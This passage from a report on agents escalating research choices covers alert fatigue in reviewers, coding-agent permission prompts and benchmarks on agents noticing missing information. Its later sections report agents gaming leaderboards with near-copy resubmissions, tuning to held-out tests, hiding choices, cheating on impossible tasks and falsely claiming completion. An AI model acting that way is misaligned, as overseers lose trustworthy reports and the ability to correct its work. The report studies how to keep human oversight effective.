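With $d = 10$ and $m = 20$, that is one third. The formula assumes that the agent can undo the default by retraining. If it can't, or if the human is likely to reject the default and the agent has no other work to do, the agent should stop and avoid spending money while it waits. IdeaHorizon's system can check whether anyone is attending to a paused agent, so it doesn't have to keep a machine running when no one is.

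Training both ways always uses more compute than taking the default, because the agent does the second run even if nobody wants it. But it avoids the delay and shows whether the choice matters. If both models lead to the same finding, and the finding means the same thing in both cases, the agent can withdraw the question.

### When several agents share one human

So far the researcher has had one agent to answer, but Chen and colleagues had five working on each fault. If several agents have questions at once, the others must wait while she answers one of them.

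Wang and colleagues model this situation. Each agent has one task, and each task lacks one piece of information, which the agent can look for in existing records or ask the human for. A task's state consists of the amount of remaining work that doesn't need the missing information, the number of failed searches, and whether the information is unresolved, the subject of a pending question, or resolved. In each period, an agent can either search or do one unit of its other work. The human is available with probability $a$ and can answer one question. An agent that has asked can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

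The aim is to minimise the expected total of four costs across all tasks: $w$ for each period a task is unfinished, $c$ for each search, $\kappa$ for interrupting the human with a question, and $\eta$ for the time the human takes to answer it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the probability that a search finds it if they do. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

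$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The denominator is the probability of $k$ failures in a row, either because the information isn't there or because the agent keeps missing it. The numerator is the probability that the information is there, the agent misses it $k$ times, and then finds it on the next search. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third.

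For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. When the human is away, another search is worthwhile if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

A successful search saves the human the time to answer, $\eta$, and saves the task an expected wait of $1/a$ periods, each with a penalty of $w$. The interruption penalty $\kappa$ affects the first threshold but not this calculation, because the agent has already incurred it. Suppose $w$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the penalty for a search is 0.1, and the human is available half the time. With the search probabilities above, an agent that has asked should keep searching until it has failed five times. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, it should ask before searching. If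 $\kappa$ is 8, it should ask after three failures, and if $\kappa$ is 60, after six.

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while the human answers, whereas searching takes time away from the work. Suppose $w$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ all equal 1, the search cost is 0.1, the human is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter. An agent with no other work has an expected cost of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. With one unit of other work, the expected costs are 3.6 and 3.55, so asking first becomes slightly better. Asking first raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the expected cost is still lower, so an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using her time badly.

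The order in which the human answers is harder to get right. An obvious method is to give each question a score for urgency and answer the highest first, but Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone is always optimal. Their example has three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the agent finds the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
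| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first, for an expected loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, for an expected loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while she answers B, which leaves her free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed separately for each of them couldn't give both orders.

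Finding the best policy exactly takes too long for more than a few tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, and use the differences to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. That was 18% less than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than finishing other work, searching once and then asking.

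Most of this saving comes from each agent sensibly weighing whether to search or ask the human. A policy that does this but ignores the other agents came within 1.2% of the optimum on average. Coordination matters more in larger groups. It saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. But when the coordinating policy assumed that the human was less available than she was, it did slightly worse on average than the policy without coordination.

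Wang and colleagues also tried the method with language model agents choosing suppliers for a purchase. Their policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the human was always available and searching was expensive. The agents made no mistakes, and a script played the human.

### Where experiments differ from the model

In the model, an agent always knows what information it lacks, how likely it is to find that information, and when it has found it. A policy for ordering questions cannot help an agent that types a threshold of 7 into a script without noticing the choice, because that agent has no question to ask.

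The agent in the model also cannot act on a guess. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because in practice an agent can proceed and redo the work if it was wrong. This is a large omission for experiments, since taking the default used by far the fewest resources in the first case of the data filter example.

Another limitation is that the model's human answers at most one question at a time, and her availability in one period doesn't affect her availability in the next. A real researcher sleeps through the night and then sits down for an hour, when she could answer several questions. The authors suggest having questions ready when such a session starts. An agent could hold its non-urgent questions and send them together before breakfast on Sunday. It could also combine questions on related choices, which the model can't represent because it gives each task a single, independent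 gap.

The model's most important assumption is that the human's answers are always correct. In the supplier example, the manager knows the longest acceptable delivery time before anyone asks. But the researcher may not have decided what she means by deception until she reads the half-truths, and a colleague might decide differently. She might also later change her mind. In the model, however, her reply settles the matter, even if she answers late at night without opening the samples.

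## Alert fatigue and the limits of the reviewer

If the researcher approves a scoring threshold late at night without opening the samples, the agent may have asked her too many questions that weekend. But people also approve things they shouldn't for other reasons, and those need different remedies.

### Four ways a reviewer can fail

Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many unimportant requests, also affects people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue".

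Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect a reviewer on the first question of the day as easily as on the fiftieth. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a test at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

Loss of skill takes longer to develop than alert fatigue. If agents grade every answer for a year, the researcher gets little practice at telling a lie from a half-truth. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then.

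Finally, a reviewer can be alert and competent but lack the context to judge what she is approving. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the shortcuts that software developers take when they supervise agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give two examples of such shortcuts from research on experienced developers: treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

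| Failure | In the invented experiment | Would fewer questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | She reads the first ten questions carefully and skims the thirtieth | Yes |
| Automation bias | She picks a threshold of 7 because the agent recommended it | Not much |
| Loss of skill | After a year of leaving the grading to agents, she can't tell whether the sample answers are half-truths | No, and she would get even less practice |
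| Approval without context | She approves a threshold of 7 without knowing that the finding depends on it | Only if each question explains more |

### The arithmetic of rare choices

Suppose the agent in the invented experiment is good at spotting consequential choices. Its recall is 90%, which means that it escalates 90% of them, and it wrongly escalates only 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Of the 8 consequential choices, it raises

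$$0.9 \times 8 = 7.2,$$

and of the 392 harmless ones it raises

$$0.1 \times 392 = 39.2.$$

The researcher therefore gets about 46 choices to decide, of which about 7 matter. The agent's precision, the share of escalated choices that are consequential, is about 16%. Here is what happens at lower false-alarm rates, if recall stays at 90% and each choice takes her half an hour:

| False-alarm rate | Choices raised | Of which consequential | Precision | Her time |
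|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 7 | 16% | 23 hours |
| 2% | 15 | 7 | 48% | 7.5 hours |
| 0.2% | 8 | 7 | 90% | 4 hours |

Precision is low because consequential choices are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of all choices that are consequential, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

In the invented experiment $\pi$ is 2%, so there are 49 harmless choices for every consequential one. To reach a precision of 50%, the agent needs a false-alarm rate below $r/49$, or about 1.8%. Better recall barely helps, since an agent that caught all 8 consequential choices but kept its false-alarm rate of 10% would have a precision of 17%. If half of the 400 choices were consequential, the original agent would have a precision of 90% with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

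An agent can reduce false alarms by asking only when it has stronger grounds, but it will then usually miss more of the consequential choices. The researcher may still properly consider more of them overall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she thinks properly about half of the questions when she gets 46, and about 90% when she gets 15 or fewer. With 46 questions, she thinks properly about 3.6 consequential choices on average. A stricter agent with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise about 13 choices, and she would think properly about 4.3 consequential ones on average.

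Grouping related choices would reduce the number of questions, as it did when four questions covered all eight consequential choices. The false alarms would probably be harder to group, because they concern unrelated things, such as a plot colour and a crashed job.

### Alarms and drug warnings in hospitals

Hospital monitors can produce far more false alarms than true ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms warning of an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous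 rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

This study counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. Research on prescribing software has measured this, and it is also closer to a researcher's situation, because the software interrupts an expert with advice about a decision. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to separate two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get more alerts than they have time to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

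The results fit overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. But responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as they should have if clinicians were becoming desensitised. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of alerts, so something else that came with more alerts could explain the pattern. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

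Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, depending on the study, and most of these overrides may be correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, yet pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only 9% of alerts justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors had not acted on those alerts, for reasons the study did not establish. Ignoring an alert from a system like this is usually the right decision, so people are tempted to ignore all of them.

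People can keep responding if the alerts are specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for certain painkillers, based on each patient's genetic results. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with no significant decline between 2020 and 2024. The study had no comparison group with generic alerts.

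A researcher with 46 questions in a weekend gets far fewer interruptions than an intensive care nurse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study with numbers closer to hers. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. But a nurse can often deal with an alert in seconds, whereas the researcher needs half an hour to judge what should count as deceptive. She would run out of time long before she became desensitised to the questions, so overload is the more likely problem.

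### Missing what is rare

People also miss things more often when they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people from the general public, attributes most misses to drifting attention.

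This matters most in the invented experiment when the researcher reads the log, where only 2% of the choices are consequential. If the agent has a false-alarm rate of 2%, about half of the questions it asks her concern consequential choices, much like the easier condition in Wolfe's experiment. So a good filter may improve her attention as well as save her time.

Reviewing a log is not exactly like a visual search experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes, and a researcher can do the same with a log entry. But participants in search experiments usually recognise the target once they look straight at it, whereas the researcher could read "threshold: 7" several times without realising that her finding depends on it. Miss rates from visual search may therefore underestimate how often she would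 miss such an entry.

### Permission prompts from coding agents

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from a company with an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most permission prompts in its coding agent with an automated check. Users approved 97% of these prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a command or change a file. (An earlier figure from the company, relayed in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.)

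A high approval rate doesn't mean much if nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

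The decline from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't easily explain why people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. Even without fatigue, most of the commands would have got through. The testers may not have expected a prompt to matter, or may not have understood the command. They also had nothing to lose in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code.

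People also respond to too many prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies on alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that in some cases hospital staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. The researcher could do the same by telling her agent on Saturday morning to stop asking and use its judgement, but she would then have no say over the scoring threshold that evening.

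Users responded very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submitted for approval. A question about what counts as deceptive is more like a plan than a request to run a command, because it is about the aim of the work and the reader can form an opinion on it. This suggests that people will engage with a small number of substantial questions. However, we don't know whether users rejected the right plans, and nobody seems to have run a test like Anthropic's with research decisions.

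### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi see these failures as part of a larger problem. Developers and regulators rely on a human reviewer to catch an agent's mistakes. She needs to pay attention, understand what the agent is doing, and know the task well enough to step in. But current agents produce more material than she can read and repeatedly ask for approval, so she falls back on rules of thumb. She also does less of the work herself, and her skills decline. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed.

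Training can make reviewer fatigue worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of what they do. A tired reviewer quickly approves a fluent explanation. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next reviewer less careful. An agent could also learn which problems people are unlikely to inspect.

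Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a potential one in their position paper. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and some of it is preliminary. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps.

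For alignment experiments, the point about skill seems most important. A researcher who stops reading model outputs will gradually find it harder to tell a half-truth from an honest mistake, which is the kind of question her agent needs her to answer. A good escalation protocol could partly offset this, since each question about deception comes with ten real answers for her to read. Mitchell and colleagues would go further and have people regularly do the task without AI. In the invented experiment, the researcher might grade 50 answers by hand before each run.

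Mitchell and colleagues also propose that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the agent's output. This is awkward for the invented experiment, because the researcher wants her own method to work, and a threshold of 5 makes it look good. A colleague would have less at stake but would need longer to understand the question. Their other organisational remedies include breaks, shifts, and rotating people between tasks, which don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired. They did not test their remedies together, and they warn that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

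### Following the agent's advice 80% of the time

Suh and colleagues report that one participant in the Atlas interviews, a computational neuroscientist, followed an agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent presented its options in a structured way, with explicit reasons.

It would be easy to take this as rubber-stamping, but the figure is compatible with very careful review. Suppose that an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Two very different reviewers could both follow 80 of them:

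| Reviewer | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Total followed | Bad advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Reads nothing and refuses one in five at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% |

Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were bad, so the 13.6% in Anthropic's study is more informative than the 97%. The Atlas figure is also one person's estimate of their own behaviour, and it covers only the occasions when the agent laid out its options in this way.

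A rising agreement rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be getting better or the reviewer may be getting lazier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long people take to review. If the decisions get harder but the reviewer doesn't slow down, she is probably reading less.

### Asking fewer questions

The simplest remedy for overload is a cap, such as ten questions per weekend. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where clinicians got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the volume by 75% by making its criteria more selective, and clinicians then accepted the alerts more readily. Because the change removed the least useful alerts, the higher acceptance may have come as much from better alerts as from fewer.

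A cap on questions works only if the agent can rank them and saves part of its allowance for later. If the agent picked ten of its 46 questions at random, only one or two would concern a consequential choice. If it asked them in order of arrival, it might use up its allowance on Friday night, before the evasive answers appeared. A cap may also encourage the agent to pack several unrelated questions into one message, so it would be better to cap the researcher's time than the number of messages.

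Digests, which combine questions into one message, reduce interruptions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interviewee said that doctors would welcome a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because they spend so much of the day thinking about the tests. But digests don't reduce the number of decisions. If the agent sent its 46 questions in three digests, the researcher would still need 23 hours to answer them properly, and she might be more tempted to skim. A digest also delays some answers. The agent should ask each question once and apply the answer wherever the same issue comes up, since clinicians who got more repeated reminders accepted fewer of them.

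Tiers sort the questions by importance. In the invented experiment, the agent might stop for the first tier, send the second in a digest with a default option, and only log the third. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison of two hospitals that used a service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% at the one that did not. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a figure of exactly 100% may mean that clinicians could not refuse the warnings. The main drawback of tiers is that a mistake in sorting becomes harder to catch. If the agent puts the scoring threshold in the third tier, along with the file names, the researcher is less likely to notice it than if there were no tiers.

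### Making the reviewer think

Asking fewer questions would do little to reduce automation bias. One remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation until the researcher has answered. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own. Hiding the recommendation also makes agreement more meaningful, because if the researcher chooses the same option as the agent 80% of the time without seeing its advice, she can't be copying it.

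Hiding the agent's recommendation leaves the reviewer without help she might need, so it suits some questions better than others. She is the authority on what she means by deception, but the agent may know more about how many seeds a reliable result requires. A message that ends "if you don't reply, I will do C" also reveals the recommendation. The agent could put the default behind a link, or choose it only because it is easy to undo and say so.

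Asking reviewers for a reason is meant to slow them down, but they can give one without thinking. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). These reasons may have been honest, but a doctor who hadn't read the alert could have given the same ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking more specific questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. A researcher could answer "which kind of deception worries you, and why?" in one sentence, which would take her a minute or two, and she could use the answer in her paper. If the agent asked for a reason every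 time, she would probably start pasting in the same one.

The last remedy is to plant test questions with known answers. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell screeners when they have spotted a planted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68% to 76%. In another, people searched for two kinds of target, but only one kind was planted, and people got no better at finding the other. Planted questions about broken scoring thresholds might therefore not help the researcher spot an unsuitable deception test.

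Chen and Howe (2016) found less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared one observer who saw many planted targets with two observers who saw none. With images that imitated tumours, the planted targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, and people seemed no better at telling images with a target from those without. The method also took a lot of work, because the planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to reduce the problem, including forcing people to wait before they respond and filming them as they search. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed.

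A researcher who gets 15 questions, half of which matter, has less need for planted questions to keep her alert. Planted questions may be more useful for measuring how well she reviews, though she can't learn much from a single weekend. A reviewer who catches half of all planted errors will catch three out of three about one time in eight. A lab would have to collect results over many runs, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance. People who know their score counts may also learn to spot the tests without reading the real questions any more carefully.

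Planted questions need a right answer, so the agent can't use one that asks what should count as deceptive. It could instead show the researcher an honest answer labelled as a lie and see whether she objects. It would then have to tell her about the test and keep her reply out of the experiment.

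## Whether the agent can judge which choices matter

Even an alert reviewer can only answer the questions she gets, and the agent picks most of them. The protocol is therefore partly circular, because it relies on the agent's judgement to find where that judgement shouldn't be trusted. In the rule $pL > c$, $p$ is the chance that the researcher would make a better choice, so the agent has to estimate how often it is wrong about what she wants. An agent that misunderstands deception will probably choose a poor scoring threshold and underestimate $p$.

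Bowkis and colleagues point out the same problem in a related task, assessing whether a model is safe. The assessment may rest on more papers than people can weigh together, so an agent could select a few key papers for them. People would then have less evidence to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

Recognising that a decision belongs to someone else can be easier than making it well, so the circularity doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from judging which choices to refer. A junior doctor who can't diagnose a rare disease may still know when to refer a patient. Likewise, the agent in the invented experiment only needs to notice that the researcher's brief doesn't define deception and that the finding depends on the definition. It can do this without knowing what she means by the word. Finding out how often agents notice such gaps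 requires testing them.

### Why an agent might not raise a choice

The agent may fail to ask a human because it doesn't notice a choice, underestimates how much the choice matters, or gains by keeping quiet. In the invented experiment, it might type a threshold of 7 into its script out of habit, without considering other numbers. It might also consider 5 but dismiss the difference as a technicality. Or, if it gets a higher score for a larger drop in deception, it might pick 5 without asking so that the researcher can't overrule it.

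The researcher isn't told about the choice in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. An agent that overlooks choices needs help finding them. An agent that underestimates their importance needs to know more about the stakes, such as what the researcher will use the result for. An agent that benefits from staying silent needs a different incentive or an outside check, since neither of the other remedies would help much.

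An agent can benefit from leaving some of its choices unreported without planning to deceive anyone. Ding and colleagues consider an agent that tries many metrics or random seeds and reports the one that clears a threshold. They argue that the agent is p-hacking, or searching for an analysis that gives a significant result, "whether or not it represents the act to itself". A typical research pipeline keeps no record of discarded comparisons, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether the agent left them out by mistake or on purpose.

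### Do agents notice what the instructions leave out?

The test closest to research is *Ambig-DS*, from the drug company Novo Nordisk (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026). It takes complete data science tasks and removes one piece of information from each. In 51 tasks, the agent could no longer tell which column it had to predict, because the team had renamed the right column and added a decoy with the same set of values. In another 61, the instructions no longer explained how the predictions would be scored. For example, an agent looking for cacti in aerial photographs didn't know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. These gaps are similar to not knowing which deception test to use, or how to turn a judge's grades into a deception rate.

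The team tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When nobody invited them to ask questions, they predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the tasks. A high error rate isn't surprising, since the two columns were about equally plausible, but the agents should have told the user they had guessed, and they almost never did. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that two columns of bicycle rental figures represented two groups of riders and predicted their sum, which was neither of the available options.

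Stoisser and colleagues then had a language model read each agent's working and final answer separately, and found that the agents often noticed the choice but rarely raised it. In its working, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the missing target in 64% of runs and hinted at it in another 25%, but none of its final answers presented the choice as something the user might want to change. GPT-5.4 did so in 4% of its answers, the highest figure for any model.

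The models failed differently when the scoring rule was missing. Four of the five showed no sign of noticing in any run, and the fifth showed none in 91% of runs. Anyone who opens the data can see two rival columns, but nothing looks wrong when a scoring rule is missing. The scoring threshold in the invented experiment is more like the missing rule, because a script with the threshold set to 7 looks finished.

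The team also let the agents ask one question before they started. In a relaxed prompt, the team told them only that they could ask a question or write "NONE". In a strict prompt, it added that they should ask only if they couldn't work out the answer themselves, and that they would be penalised for unnecessary questions. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the percentage of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked, and the second is the percentage of complete tasks in which it asked. A perfect agent would get 100 / 0.

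| Model | Missing target, relaxed | Missing target, strict | Missing scoring rule, relaxed | Missing scoring rule, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |

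With the relaxed prompt, most of the models asked a question whether or not anything was missing. Many of these questions were trivial. On complete versions of the target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. With the strict prompt, four of the five models almost stopped asking about the scoring rule. A researcher who tells her agent not to ask unnecessary questions may therefore find that it doesn't ask the necessary ones either.

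Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others. Without an invitation to ask questions, it never mentioned the missing scoring rule, but under the strict prompt it asked about the rule in 70% of tasks. The invitation seems to have made the model look for gaps. This suggests that a researcher shouldn't wait for her agent to volunteer questions. Before each stage of the work, she could require it to list what that stage needs that her brief doesn't supply.

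Asking helped when the agents did it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.56 on the complete target tasks and 0.32 on the incomplete ones. When it could ask, its score on the incomplete tasks rose to 0.52.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Some choices in the invented experiment, such as how to count evasive answers, arise only after the agent has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on gaps of this kind in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They built 300 software engineering and database query tasks, each with three to five gaps. A gap could be an unspecified value, an ambiguous request or a pair of conflicting instructions. An agent had to resolve every gap to complete the task. It could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about the gaps.

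Recall here is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a gap:

| Model | Recall, databases | Precision, databases | Recall, software | Precision, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

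Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results on the database tasks. It solved 91% of them in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information up front, but only 39% when it had to ask for missing information. On the software tasks, every model solved less than 10% when it had to ask.

Opus 4.6 rarely found the gaps in advance. Its recall fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description and no access to the database. So a single round of questions on Friday afternoon would probably miss many of the choices that matter.

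The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and carried on confidently with wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Noticing a problem and acting on it therefore seem to be separate skills, which fits the results of Stoisser and colleagues.

### How far these tasks resemble research

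The gaps in these benchmarks have right answers. Trinh and colleagues, for example, accepted a gap only if it had a single correct resolution and the task would fail without it. The right scoring threshold, by contrast, depends on what the researcher wants to know, and the experiment produces a neat result whichever value the agent picks. As one researcher told Suh and colleagues, such choices depend on taste, which the agent lacks.

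Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks rely heavily on general engineering practice, so models fill gaps with common patterns. The terms in a database query are often specific to one organisation, which makes a missing definition easier to notice. Code for an alignment experiment, like other software, is full of common patterns, and a threshold of 7 or a single training run looks like an ordinary convention. If this explanation is right, recall in alignment experiments may be closer to recall in software tasks, where no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps.

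Research agents can often try both options, and then they need little judgement about whether a choice matters, as long as they have noticed it. Newer models may also do better than those in the tables.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, tested research decisions more directly, but their evidence is weak. Their benchmark has 2,000 short descriptions of research projects and includes the yes-or-no question of whether an agent should get a user's confirmation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered this question correctly in half of 50 test cases, which is no better than guessing. But the team used programmed rules to set the correct answers, and in a check on an earlier version of the benchmark, another model agreed with those answers in only 15 of 60 cases. DeepSeek's low score may therefore reflect disagreement with the rules rather than poor judgement. A very small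 model trained on the benchmark got all 50 cases right, but it may just have learned the rules.

### When silence pays

Unlike these benchmarks, the alignment runs at Arcadia Impact unintentionally gave the agents much to gain by hiding a choice. In the set-up the team described in August 2026, each agent submits findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. Every submission gets a score on a held-out test, whose data the agents can't see, and the score appears on a leaderboard. The agents can read each other's work, and a run produces a couple of hundred submissions. The team described three tasks.

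In one run, the agents taught a model bundles of made-up associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing item. This was the run the researcher thought had gone smoothly, but one agent was submitting near-copies of its work to exploit noise in the held-out score. Another had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. A third had dismissed the practice score as uninformative and begun optimising directly against the held-out score.

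Optimising against the held-out score and resubmitting near-copies were consequential choices because they changed what a high score meant. A held-out test works as an independent check only if nobody tunes their work to it. The agents had good reason not to ask a human, who would probably have told them to stop.

The agents behaved worse on a task with a vaguer goal. They had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, and language models judged the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the judges scored, decided the scores were noisy, and kept resubmitting the same text. When the team told them to do good science instead, they mostly stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score. An agent could likewise neglect a rule about escalation if its brief also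 tells it to get the best score it can.

A rerun of this task gives some evidence that the competition was to blame. One agent restarted with no memory of the earlier work and went back to collecting real data, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing the score. The team also notes that it had decided the post's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable.

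The best run was on backdoors, where the agents had to design their own tests. The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score left to gain. Three tasks are too few to establish this, but the result suggests that the hypothetical researcher should ask her agent to find out whether her method works, and not reward it for a larger drop in deception.

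Pressure to succeed also produces misreporting outside research. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

### Asking a copy of the agent

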